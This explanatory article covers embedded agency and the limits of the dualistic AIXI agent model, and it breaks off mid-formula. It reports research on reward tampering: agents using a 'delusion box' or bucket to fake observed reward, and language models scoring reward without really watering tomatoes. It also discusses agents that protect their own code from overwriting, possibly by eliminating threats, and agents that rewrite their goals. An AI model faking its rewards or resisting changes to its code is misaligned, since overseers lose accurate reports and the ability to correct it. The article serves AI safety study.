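# Modelling an agent as separate from its world: when the isolated-optimiser model misleads

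## What does it mean to model an agent as separate from its environment?

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a chess program, a delivery robot, a shopper or a firm. Most theories of how an agent should choose begin by dividing the world into the agent and its environment, which is everything else. The two interact only through fixed inputs and outputs. This is the isolated model, also called dualistic, decoupled or Cartesian (after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances).

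Every real agent is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. A robot's controller runs on a chip inside the robot, so driving into a pond could destroy the controller. The isolated model leaves this out. The omission is often harmless and makes the problem solvable, but it sometimes leads an agent to choose actions that are bad by its own objective.

### The loop of actions and percepts

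In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) divides the interaction between agent and environment into cycles. In each cycle, the agent issues an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and the agent's policy is the rule that turns a history into its next action. A policy π gives a probability π(a | h) to each action a after history h, and an environment μ gives a probability μ(e | h, a) to each percept e after that history and action. Each percept can therefore depend on everything the agent has done.

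Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, likewise specifies that agent and environment affect each other only through a defined interface and that neither can observe the other's inner workings.

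The agent's objective is to maximise the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of m cycles, so the best policy is the one with the highest total. The notation for this is "arg max". Where max f(x) is the largest value of a function f, arg max f(x) is the input that produces it. If going left scores 3 and going right scores 5, the max is 5 and the arg max is "right". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call arg max the simplest model of dualistic optimisation. It needs a set of actions and a function that maps each action to an outcome with a score. If the agent knows the environment completely and everything is finite, it can in principle run every possible behaviour through the function and keep the best.

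An agent that does not know its environment needs a hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which it assigns some probability. After each percept, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the percept's probability under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. For example, if two hypotheses each have weight 0.5 and the agent receives a percept that had probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The agent then plans using the weighted average of its hypotheses.

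### AIXI

Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, takes this scheme as far as it will go. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

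It is easiest to read from the right.

- The letter q stands for a program, which is one candidate world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Simple worlds count for more.
- U is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only those programs that, given the actions a₁ to a_m as input, print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to o_m r_m. The percepts already received are part of that string, so a program that got any of them wrong drops out. All of AIXI's learning happens here.
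- The square bracket is the total reward from the present cycle k to the last cycle m.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action for the situation that results. The arg max at the far left returns the action to take now.

The formula has no term for the machine that carries out the calculation. The actions enter as inputs to q, so no candidate world has to specify where they come from. Each later max also assumes that the agent will still exist in that cycle and be as capable of maximising as it is today.

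### What separation buys

The first benefit is that choice is well defined. Since actions are free inputs, every action gets a score, including those the agent will never take. An agent that predicts its own action like any other event can lose this benefit, because once it is certain what it will do, the alternatives have probability zero and their expected results are undefined.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish world models by what they model. A world model may predict observations from actions (a model of the environment), actions from observations (a model of the agent), or the stream of both together. The isolated model is of the environment alone, which makes it far bigger in one of their examples. There, the environment is a hidden bit that the agent reads through noise. One action re-randomises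 the bit and the other holds it still. Because an agent could in theory hold the bit indefinitely and keep collecting evidence about it, a complete environment model needs infinitely many states. If the environment is connected to a controller that never holds more than twice in a row, a finite model covers everything that will actually happen. But the finite model can't be used to decide whether to hold a third time, because planning requires comparing what the agent will do with what it won't, and only the environment model covers both.

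Separation also makes the mathematics manageable. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, has a standard model of the environment called the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that every such process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and unchanging, and that dynamic programming, which works out the values of states from one another, can find one. The paper also notes that adopting this model has left the field with a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

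Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state the central optimality result for AIXI in *From AGI to ASI*: no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Hutter adds that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI is incomputable. A program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but the program cannot detect when that has happened.

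*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a more general guarantee about prediction, which Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. If the agent initially gives the true environment any positive weight, its forecasts of the whole future, under the policy it is following, converge with probability one to the true probabilities. Few results about learning assume so little. The true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, but it need not be stable or repetitive. The agent's total prediction loss is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the initial weight on the true environment. If weights halve for every bit of program length, log(1/w) is the length of the shortest program for the true environment, so a simple environment is quick to learn.

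### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what the isolated model leaves out. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself, and nothing that happens on the screen can hurt him.

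Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed actions into, only an environment, and her own decision is one of the facts about that environment. In Demski and Garrabrant's phrase, "Emmy is the universe poking itself." They list four marks of an embedded agent such as Emmy:

- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
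- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- it consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that the items on the list overlap. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and an environment much bigger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own. They use AIXI as their formal model of Alexei, and say they feel they understand Alexei in a way they do not yet understand Emmy.

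### Five assumptions

The four marks describe the agent, but splitting the model into its assumptions is more useful for judging a particular application. "The agent is separate" combines at least five assumptions, and a situation can violate one while the others hold.

Modelling an agent as separate from its environment means assuming that nothing in the environment can alter or destroy the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist in this sense, because its actions adapt to what it perceives but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A real agent's policy and records sit in memory that heat, intruders or the agent's own clumsiness can change. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports Orseau and Ring's finding that agents that store their history in the environment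 cannot always be certain whether something has modified it.

Modelling an agent as separate from its environment assumes that its inputs and rewards arrive intact and that it cannot tamper with them. *REALab* (2020) identifies this as a standing assumption of reinforcement learning, where the reward an agent observes is taken to always match the true one. In a physical system, however, some program computes the reward, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that an agent that maximises the program's output may have an incentive to change the program. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test worlds, includes an agent that earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. The agent can put a bucket over its head that makes every plant look watered. The bucket corrupts the agent's inputs without harming the agent or changing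 its policy.

The isolated model treats an agent's action as an intervention from outside, independent of everything else in the world. Wyeth and Hutter show where this assumption enters the mathematics. The joint prior weight of a policy and an environment is the product of their separate weights, so evidence about one is no evidence about the other. But if a second robot in the warehouse runs the same software, one robot's turn at a junction can be excellent evidence of what the other will do at the next, even if neither influences the other. Meulemans and colleagues name two ways such similarity arises. Agents may have a common origin, as with several AIs built on one base model, or they may separately arrive at the same solution to the same task.

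The model assumes that the world reacts only to the agent's actions. Another of the gridworlds has a room with two boxes, where a hostile party guesses the agent's next choice and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. This fits the assumption, because the guess is based on the agent's past choices and the model allows the environment to depend on the whole history. The assumption fails if the hostile party reads the agent's code before its first move, or if someone acts on the agent's internal forecasts, which were never among its actions. Whether agents choose independently is a separate question, because two identical robots can make correlated choices without anyone predicting what either will do.

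Finally, the agent is large enough to hold a true model of the world. The convergence theorem depends on this condition, called realizability or "grain of truth". Alexei meets it by stipulation. An embedded agent has trouble meeting it because the agent is part of the world it must model, and a part rarely has room for a full description of the whole. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) builds this relationship into its definitions by treating the environment as a computation that runs the agent as one of its parts. Unlimited computing power does not solve the problem for AIXI. Its hypotheses are computable worlds and AIXI is incomputable, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, it cannot consider itself part of the environment or consider a world with other AIXI agents in it. The theorem no longer applies to AIXI in such a world.

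### Self-damaging optimisation

Breaking one of these assumptions is not always harmful. A chess program, for example, is a physical object but loses nothing by ignoring that fact. This report uses "self-damaging optimisation" as a working term for the harmful cases, in which optimisation leaves an agent worse off by its own objective because of an effect its model omits. The definition excludes badly chosen goals, where the agent achieves its objective but its designers are unhappy with the result. It also excludes bad luck, where the model was right but the outcome was poor by chance.

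A delivery robot earns 1 point per step for 100 steps. Before the first step, someone offers it 10 points for its battery. The robot's model treats the robot as Alexei treats himself, assuming that it will keep working whatever happens to the things around it, and the model counts the battery as one of those things.

| Choice | Score in the robot's model | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the battery | 100 | 100 |
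| Sell the battery | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 |

Arg max returns "sell". The robot stops where it stands with 10 points, 90 fewer than it would have had by ignoring the offer.

The arithmetic is correct, and a more powerful optimiser using the same model would also sell. With n steps of work left and a price of p, selling is worth p + n under the model and keeping the battery is worth n, so selling looks better at any price above zero. In fact, selling yields only p. The robot would sell the battery for a single point, and the more work it had left, the more it would lose. Only one of the five assumptions has failed. The reward signal is accurate, there are no copies or predictors, and the world is tiny.

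In another of the gridworlds, whisky has the same role as the battery. An agent can walk to a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking raises its exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9, so it then takes very long to reach the gold. Off-policy learning algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the value of the best policy, assuming the agent can follow it. They value the moment after the drink as if the agent would now walk straight to the coin, which makes whisky plus gold look better than gold alone. The later maxima in Hutter's formula rest on the same assumption. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa estimate the value of what the agent really does, including its random moves, and learn that drinking leads to poor results. The agent receives a signal showing whether it has drunk, but this doesn't help the off-policy learner,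 because the best policy for a drunk agent is still to go straight to the gold.

An isolated agent will not necessarily sell its battery. An environment in which every reward after the sale is zero, whatever the agent does, fits the isolated model, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains it. But separation makes this effect easy to leave out when a person writes the model, and an agent that has to learn the model may struggle to get the evidence in time. Hutter described this difficulty in 2003 for robots with bodies. Such a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop, with zero reward from then on and "too little time to learn" how to look after itself. He proposed building in some ability to survive from the start, as animals have reflexes and a protected childhood. Whether experience could ever teach an isolated agent that it depends on its own hardware is the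 question behind the anvil problem, named for an agent that might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

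## Would an agent that cannot represent its own hardware destroy it?

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, sets out the anvil problem as a dialogue, drawing partly on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument has three steps:

1. AIXI's hypothesis class contains no world that computes AIXI.
2. AIXI therefore cannot represent the loss of its own computation.
3. AIXI therefore sees no special danger in dropping an anvil on its own computer, and may do so out of curiosity.

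The first step is correct. The second is only partly right, because AIXI can expect its percepts to stop without knowing what produces them. Whether the third follows depends on what the agent has already learned and what it is rewarded for. An agent like AIXI could destroy its own hardware, but careful early training or a well-designed reward might prevent it.

### No world in the class computes AIXI

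Because AIXI is incomputable, any world that contains the computer running it lies outside its hypothesis class. Limiting the agent's computing power does not solve this problem. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, but it needs roughly t × 2^l steps per cycle itself. If l is 1,000, that is more than 10^300 times the limit, so AIXItl also falls outside its own hypothesis class.

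Either agent can still model the chip it runs on as a physical object. A program in the class could describe the chip's size, wiring and temperature, and roughly how it behaves. Bensinger objects that no hypothesis identifies this object with the agent doing the hypothesising. AIXI therefore cannot consider the possibility that it is part of the world, although it can consider every computable way the world might be.

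### Death as missing probability

The formula for AIXI seems to support the second step, since it assumes that the agent will act in every later cycle. But its candidate worlds can end. Cole Wyeth, who has written with Hutter on AIXI, points out in a comment on Bensinger's essay that some programs in the class stop printing but run forever, so an agent in such a world would receive no further percepts.

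Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into an account of death. It rests on the idea of a semimeasure. A probability distribution divides a total of exactly 1 among the possible outcomes, whereas a semimeasure may divide less than 1. AIXI needs semimeasures because no general method can tell in advance which programs will stop printing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing amount as the probability that the agent dies at this step:

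$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e in world ν, after history h and action a. If a world assigns probability 0.6 to a green light, 0.3 to a red light and 0 to every other percept, the remaining 0.1 is the agent's chance of dying. Death means that no percept arrives, and since a policy needs a percept to respond to, the agent takes no further actions.

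Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this way is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. AIXI can therefore weigh the risk of death without a symbol for death or a concept of a chip.

Because dying is worth 0, subtracting the same amount from every reward can make an agent choose to die. Suppose an agent can either work for ten more steps at +0.5 per step or press a button that kills it at once. Working is worth 5, so the agent works. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each step of work earns −0.5 and working is worth −5. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent presses the button.

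| Choice | Work earns +0.5 per step | Work earns −0.5, death 0 | Work earns −0.5, death −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for ten steps | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Press the button | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Better option | Work | Press | Work |

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. Here the subtraction does change it, because it doesn't apply to the reward for death, which appears nowhere in the agent's design. If the designer adds an explicit death state and lowers its reward along with the others, as in the last column, the agent goes back to preserving itself.

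Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it seeks death whenever it can. They suggest that designers might exploit this by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They also warn that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

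*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) argues that reading the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as reading it as death. The paper calculates expected utility with Choquet integrals, which handle probabilities that are only partly specified. In a simple case like the button, this amounts to assuming the worst about the missing share. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst is 0 for ever, which is the same as death. If they lie between −1 and 0, the worst is −1 for ever, and the agent would leave the button alone. So whether the agent destroys itself depends on how the missing probability is interpreted, as well as on the reward range.

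### Would AIXI expect the anvil to be fatal?

An agent that can represent its own death gains little from this if it expects death in the wrong circumstances. Bensinger argues that AIXI's preference for short programs makes it hard for AIXI to predict death correctly. Suppose one program reproduces everything the robot has experienced and then stops when the anvil lands. A shorter program reproduces the same experiences and carries on, because it needs no instruction to stop. AIXI has never seen its percepts stop, so none of its evidence favours the longer program.

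Bensinger has a fictional character, Xia, defend AIXI. Xia argues that a good predictor shown the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 would expect 2 and then perhaps zeros for ever, so AIXI can predict an ending it has never seen. Bensinger replies that a robot's life before it reaches a cliff looks nothing like a countdown.

A commenter, Cyan, made a better objection. A program that models the whole laboratory has to predict what happens when an anvil crushes the chip. To predict that the percepts continue as before, it needs an exception to its own physics for the chip, which makes the program longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every program in the class already has to treat the chip as special, because the agent's percepts come from it.

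Both points seem right, and together they are less worrying than Bensinger's argument. A program that reads the percepts from the chip's memory would presumably read blanks or noise from the wreckage. If those readings decoded as low rewards, the agent would avoid the anvil as firmly as if it expected to die. But nobody has proved that programs of this kind would dominate AIXI's predictions, and whether they would may depend on which programming language is used to measure program length.

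Experience can also push the estimate the wrong way. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step and the other is safe. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about 1 to 200. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky world, and the agent learns nothing from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it follows, falls towards zero whatever the true risk.

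This doesn't extend to actions it never takes. In one of their examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so it can go on believing that the cliff is deadly. Likewise, AIXI will remain wary of the anvil if it starts out wary and stays away, but years of safe operation won't teach it to be careful if it starts out unconcerned.

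### Is trial and error to blame?

Even an agent unconcerned about its hardware needs some reason to destroy it, and Bensinger suggests a few. A robot that has noticed grit on its camera lens might smash the camera, hoping to see better. One that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff might jump to find out. Both robots would be testing a reasonable guess with an action they can't undo.

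Several critics of the anvil problem say the whole difficulty is that any learner may take an irreversible action before it knows better, whether or not it can represent itself. Cyan remarked that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed Cyan's own children long ago if their parents had not been watching.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) formalises this objection for agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in whatever environment they face. To have that guarantee, an agent must try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or ends up incapacitated, in the sense that it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

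The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a "heaven", where rewards stay near-maximal for ever and it could safely stop exploring. The theorem does not depend on whether the agent can represent its own hardware, so dualism is not necessary for self-destruction. It does not apply to AIXI, which is not guaranteed to eventually do well in every environment and explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward.

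Bensinger accepts that ignorance is part of the problem, but separates it from bias. A newborn that has never seen anything dangerous may drop an anvil on its head because it lacks data, and more data would fix that. Bensinger claims that AIXI starts with the wrong assumptions, which even unlimited data might not fix. In reply to Cyan, he says the issue is whether AIXI "ever grows up into a consistently rational agent".

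People and AIXI differ in what they can learn from watching others. People have never experienced their own deaths, yet they avoid falling anvils because they have seen or heard what happens to bodies like theirs. If AIXI watches an anvil crush an identical machine, its own percepts continue, and it treats the crushed machine as just another object it observes.

Two commenters proposed ways to give an agent more evidence about its hardware. matheist imagined several AIXItl agents in a room, with cables that let each read the others' observations and rewards. If an anvil fell on one, the rest would read garbage from its cable. For each remaining agent, the simplest explanation of all the data might be that every machine of this type, including its own, works the same way. itaibn0 imagined a single agent running on machines in different places. Whenever it lost a machine, it could no longer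 see or act in that place, so it would soon learn that losing machines reduces its reward.

These proposals answer part of Bensinger's case. They describe evidence that an agent could collect without dying, and AIXI's prediction methods are good at finding patterns in such evidence. The proposals don't explain how the agent would infer the effect of losing all its machines from the effect of losing one. Even an agent that has survived losing nine of its ten machines has not observed the loss of the last one.

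### Training, souls and pain

Parents don't wait for children to work out the physics of traffic. They shout when a child runs into the road. Engineers could do something similar for AIXI by lowering its reward as it approaches an anvil or a cliff. Bensinger raises three difficulties:

- The agent learns which things its supervisors think are dangerous. If they overlook a threat, it has no reason to worry about it.
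- Small punishments near the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. To outweigh that possibility, the expected punishment may have to be about as large as all the reward that the agent could still earn.
- The agent may notice that punishment comes only when a person's hand is near the button. Once the supervisors leave, it can approach the cliff unpunished.

The first difficulty applies to any training by reward, and a self-model wouldn't reveal threats that nobody understands. The third is more serious because it means the training could fail just when the agent is on its own.

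According to Wyeth, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. People historically believed that their souls were separate from their bodies, yet most of them kept themselves alive. An agent could also learn about its body by watching itself through its own camera. Wyeth adds that the agent might still fail to model the part that produces and stores its actions, which is the part the anvil would hit.

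The comparison with souls also leaves out pain. People who expected to survive death still found injury painful, so they learned to avoid it. Engineers could give a robot an equivalent, such as a heat sensor that lowers its reward whenever its chip passes 80 °C. The robot would learn to keep away from fires without knowing that it has a chip.

The essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that people depend on pain to protect them far more than they realise. People born without a sense of pain, and those who lose it to leprosy or diabetes, injure themselves repeatedly. One Scottish woman with a rare pair of mutations regularly burns and cuts herself doing housework. When she broke an arm as a child, she did not seek treatment until it had set at an odd angle. People with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but do not find it unpleasant, maim and even kill themselves.

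Warnings are a poor substitute for pain. The physician Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and alerted patients who could feel neither. The patients ignored the alerts because stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

These patients knew that they had bodies and that damage to their bodies mattered, so their injuries count against Bensinger's suggestion that people avoid anvils because they can think of themselves as part of nature. The injuries also count against Hutter's comparison, since the believers in souls who managed well enough had pain to help them. Representing one's own hardware seems neither necessary nor sufficient for looking after it.

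Pain is also an incomplete safeguard, because it works best when damage builds up gradually or when small injuries resemble large ones. A robot that has been knocked a few times may learn to avoid heavy falling objects, but some dangers give no warning. Bensinger's example is a robot that rescues climbers. It can't simply learn to stay away from cliffs, and a single wrong movement could destroy it.

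### Recomputing the intended actions

Wyeth and Hutter argued about the anvil problem for some time before they realised that they disagreed because they were filling a gap in AIXI's definition in different ways. The definition fixes what AIXI does after any history it could produce itself, but not after an off-policy history, which contains actions AIXI would not have chosen. Tampering creates such histories. For example, if engineers run a current through the chip, the robot may move its arm right when AIXI's policy called for left.

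The obvious extension of AIXI takes the recorded actions as given and acts as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. You can learn from the friend's blunders what the buttons do, but not why someone pressed them. This version of AIXI would learn what happens when the arm moves right, but not that current in the chip changes its actions, because its record doesn't distinguish choices from malfunctions. Wyeth thinks this version might well drop the anvil.

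Wyeth's repair makes AIXI deterministic by fixing a rule for breaking ties. Its policy then gives exactly one action for each history, so the agent can work out what it would have chosen from its percepts alone. It calculates its first action, combines that with the first percept to calculate the second, and continues up to the present. It then uses these recomputed actions instead of the recorded ones. If it can also see its own arm, it can compare the action it intended with the movement it observed.

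Suppose the engineers apply the current ten times, and each time the arm moves the wrong way. If the current is irrelevant and the arm goes wrong once in a hundred moves, ten failures in a row have a probability of 10^−20, but they are almost certain if the current reverses the command. Even if the reversal hypothesis takes 50 more bits to write down, which makes its starting weight about 10^15 times smaller, it ends up with nearly 100,000 times the weight of the other.

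From many such experiments, the agent could work out how heat, current and pressure affect its actions. It would then predict from the same physics that a falling anvil would permanently corrupt its actions, perhaps leaving it with zero reward from then on, so it would avoid the anvil. It would still have no hypothesis in which the chip computes its choices, and would treat the chip as a part of the world that can interfere with the effects of those choices.

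Wyeth proves a theorem that supports the first part of this story. Let π be the agent's policy and μ the environment, and let c give the probability that tampering turns each intended action into some other action. There are two ways to describe the result. In one, a corrupted policy π_c acts in the original environment. In the other, the original policy acts in an extended environment μ_c, which alters each action before responding to it. The theorem states that every sequence of percepts e has the same probability under both descriptions:

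$$P(e \mid \pi_c,\mu)=P(e \mid \pi,\mu_c)$$

Suppose that moving left earns a reward and that tampering reverses one move in ten. An agent that always intends to move left earns the reward 90 per cent of the time, whether the fault counts as part of the agent or part of the world. If the tampering and the original environment are both computable, together they form an environment in AIXI's hypothesis class, so AIXI can learn about the tampering as it would about anything else.

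One worry about this repair is that the agent might conclude that its choices never make any difference, because the chip's physics produces the action with or without tampering. Wyeth instead expects the evidence to favour the view that the agent's choices work under normal conditions and fail under interference. When nobody is interfering, the recomputed action predicts the observed movement perfectly, whereas predicting the movement from the chip's physics is very hard.

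The extension from tampering with hardware to destroying it with an anvil is an informal argument and not part of the theorem. It assumes a very good approximation of AIXI, since the agent must recompute its past choices accurately. It also assumes that engineers let the agent learn about the outside world and tamper with its hardware harmlessly before they give it powerful actuators. Without that early training, the agent would have no more reason to avoid the anvil than before. Joint AIXI and reflective AIXI, two variants that Wyeth and Hutter discuss, instead change what the agent can represent.

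The effects of upgrades are harder to analyse than those of damage. An approximate AIXI that gained computing power might treat its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and then seek more computing power to prevent further corruption, but Wyeth could not prove that it would.

The repair also depends on intact memory. Bensinger had already objected that AIXI always expects its future actions to follow from its present memories, however much it learns about the hardware that stores them. The agent can detect interference with the arm by recomputing its intended actions and comparing them with what it sees. If someone alters the stored percepts instead, the agent recomputes its actions from a false history and may have nothing to compare them with.

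## What does an agent do when it can alter its own inputs, goals or code?

An agent that can reach its own sensors or files can, for example, feed itself false observations, replace its goal or rewrite the program that chooses its actions. What it does depends on how it values the future. If its goal concerns only its future inputs, it has a reason to fake them. If it judges the future by whatever goal it will have by then, it has a reason to adopt an easier one. If it judges by its present goal and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour, it leaves the goal alone. If its model omits the effect of the change, as the isolated model does, it has no reason to avoid it and may damage itself by accident.

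### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an agent similar to AIXI that can choose what it sees. The agent's environment has two parts, an inner environment and a "delusion box". The inner environment is the world proper, which sends out an observation at each step. The observation passes through the delusion box, a function d that turns one observation into another, before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the program for d as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it output any observation, whatever is happening in the world.

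Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to give itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Yes, to replace the world with a sequence that is easy to predict |
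| Knowledge-seeking | How much it narrows down which world it is in | Not consistently, because outputs it wrote itself say nothing new about the world |

The argument for the reward-seeking agent compares two values. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent gives probability p to the box existing, and it expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, because it yields a reward of 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

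$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and 91 per cent sure if honest work earns 0.9.

The goal-seeking agent will fake its observations even when the chance of success is much lower. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the real goal is ten steps away and three faked observations would satisfy the goal's definition, a 1/128 chance that faking works is enough for the agent to try it.

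The reward-seeking agent changes only the reward and can still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see their environment.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) calls these arguments "not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau call them statements and arguments rather than theorems. One gap is that the arguments assume the agent has already explored enough to be nearly certain about the box. An agent that explores only when it expects to profit might never learn enough about it.

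Using the box serves the reward-seeking agent's objective, because that objective is the reward it observes, and the box maximises that reward. The designers lose out, because they wanted the reward to track something in the world.

Hibbard's remedy is to change the objective so that the agent learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight. An owner who hears nothing from the kitchen infers that the dogs are resting there, and wants them to be well, not merely to see pictures of happy dogs. An agent with such a goal would avoid the box because false observations would make its model less accurate. Hibbard shows this in two worked examples but does not prove it in general. The designer must also describe what the agent should look for in a model it hasn't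 learned yet.

The tomato garden in *AI Safety Gridworlds* contains a small delusion box, a bucket that makes every plant look watered. Both of the deep-learning agents trained there in 2017 learned to use it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the same garden to language models as text, without further training. GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.26 but scored 3.41 for tomatoes that were really watered. One of the four models, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not mention tomatoes or any other objective, so a gap between the two scores doesn't show that a model knew what its designers wanted and preferred the bucket.

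### When the world can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code is stored in the inner environment. (Orseau and Ring's later theory of space-time embedded intelligence removes the outside computer.) The agent dies when another program replaces it, but the percepts continue. In Martin and colleagues' account, death means that no more percepts arrive, and its probability is the amount by which the probabilities of all possible next percepts fall short of one.

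Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can become too cautious to learn. Suppose pressing a button deletes its code for one step and then restores it. After enough experience, the agent will never press the button again, so it won't notice if the button later becomes harmless.

They then argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. In their simplified case, only two programs can run: the original and a "simpleton" that sets the box to output zero reward. The original sets the box to output a reward of 1. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's objective. It can still see the world, so it can watch for threats to its code.

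The other agents face harder choices. A prediction-seeking agent also wants to keep its code, but it has to look at the world to spot threats, and looking causes prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau say it could do this by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent needs its code too, but keeping the code intact doesn't by itself bring knowledge, so the agent has to do more than survive.

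This result is the reverse of the anvil problem, since an agent whose model includes the danger to its own code protects that code, perhaps more strongly than its designers would like. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and they only presume that a learning agent would end up behaving similarly.

### Three ways to judge a new goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, leave the inputs alone and let the agent change itself. Each of its actions has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. (A utility function scores histories, as reward does, but can take the agent's actions into account.)

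Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on its value function, the formula by which it estimates how good an action is:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
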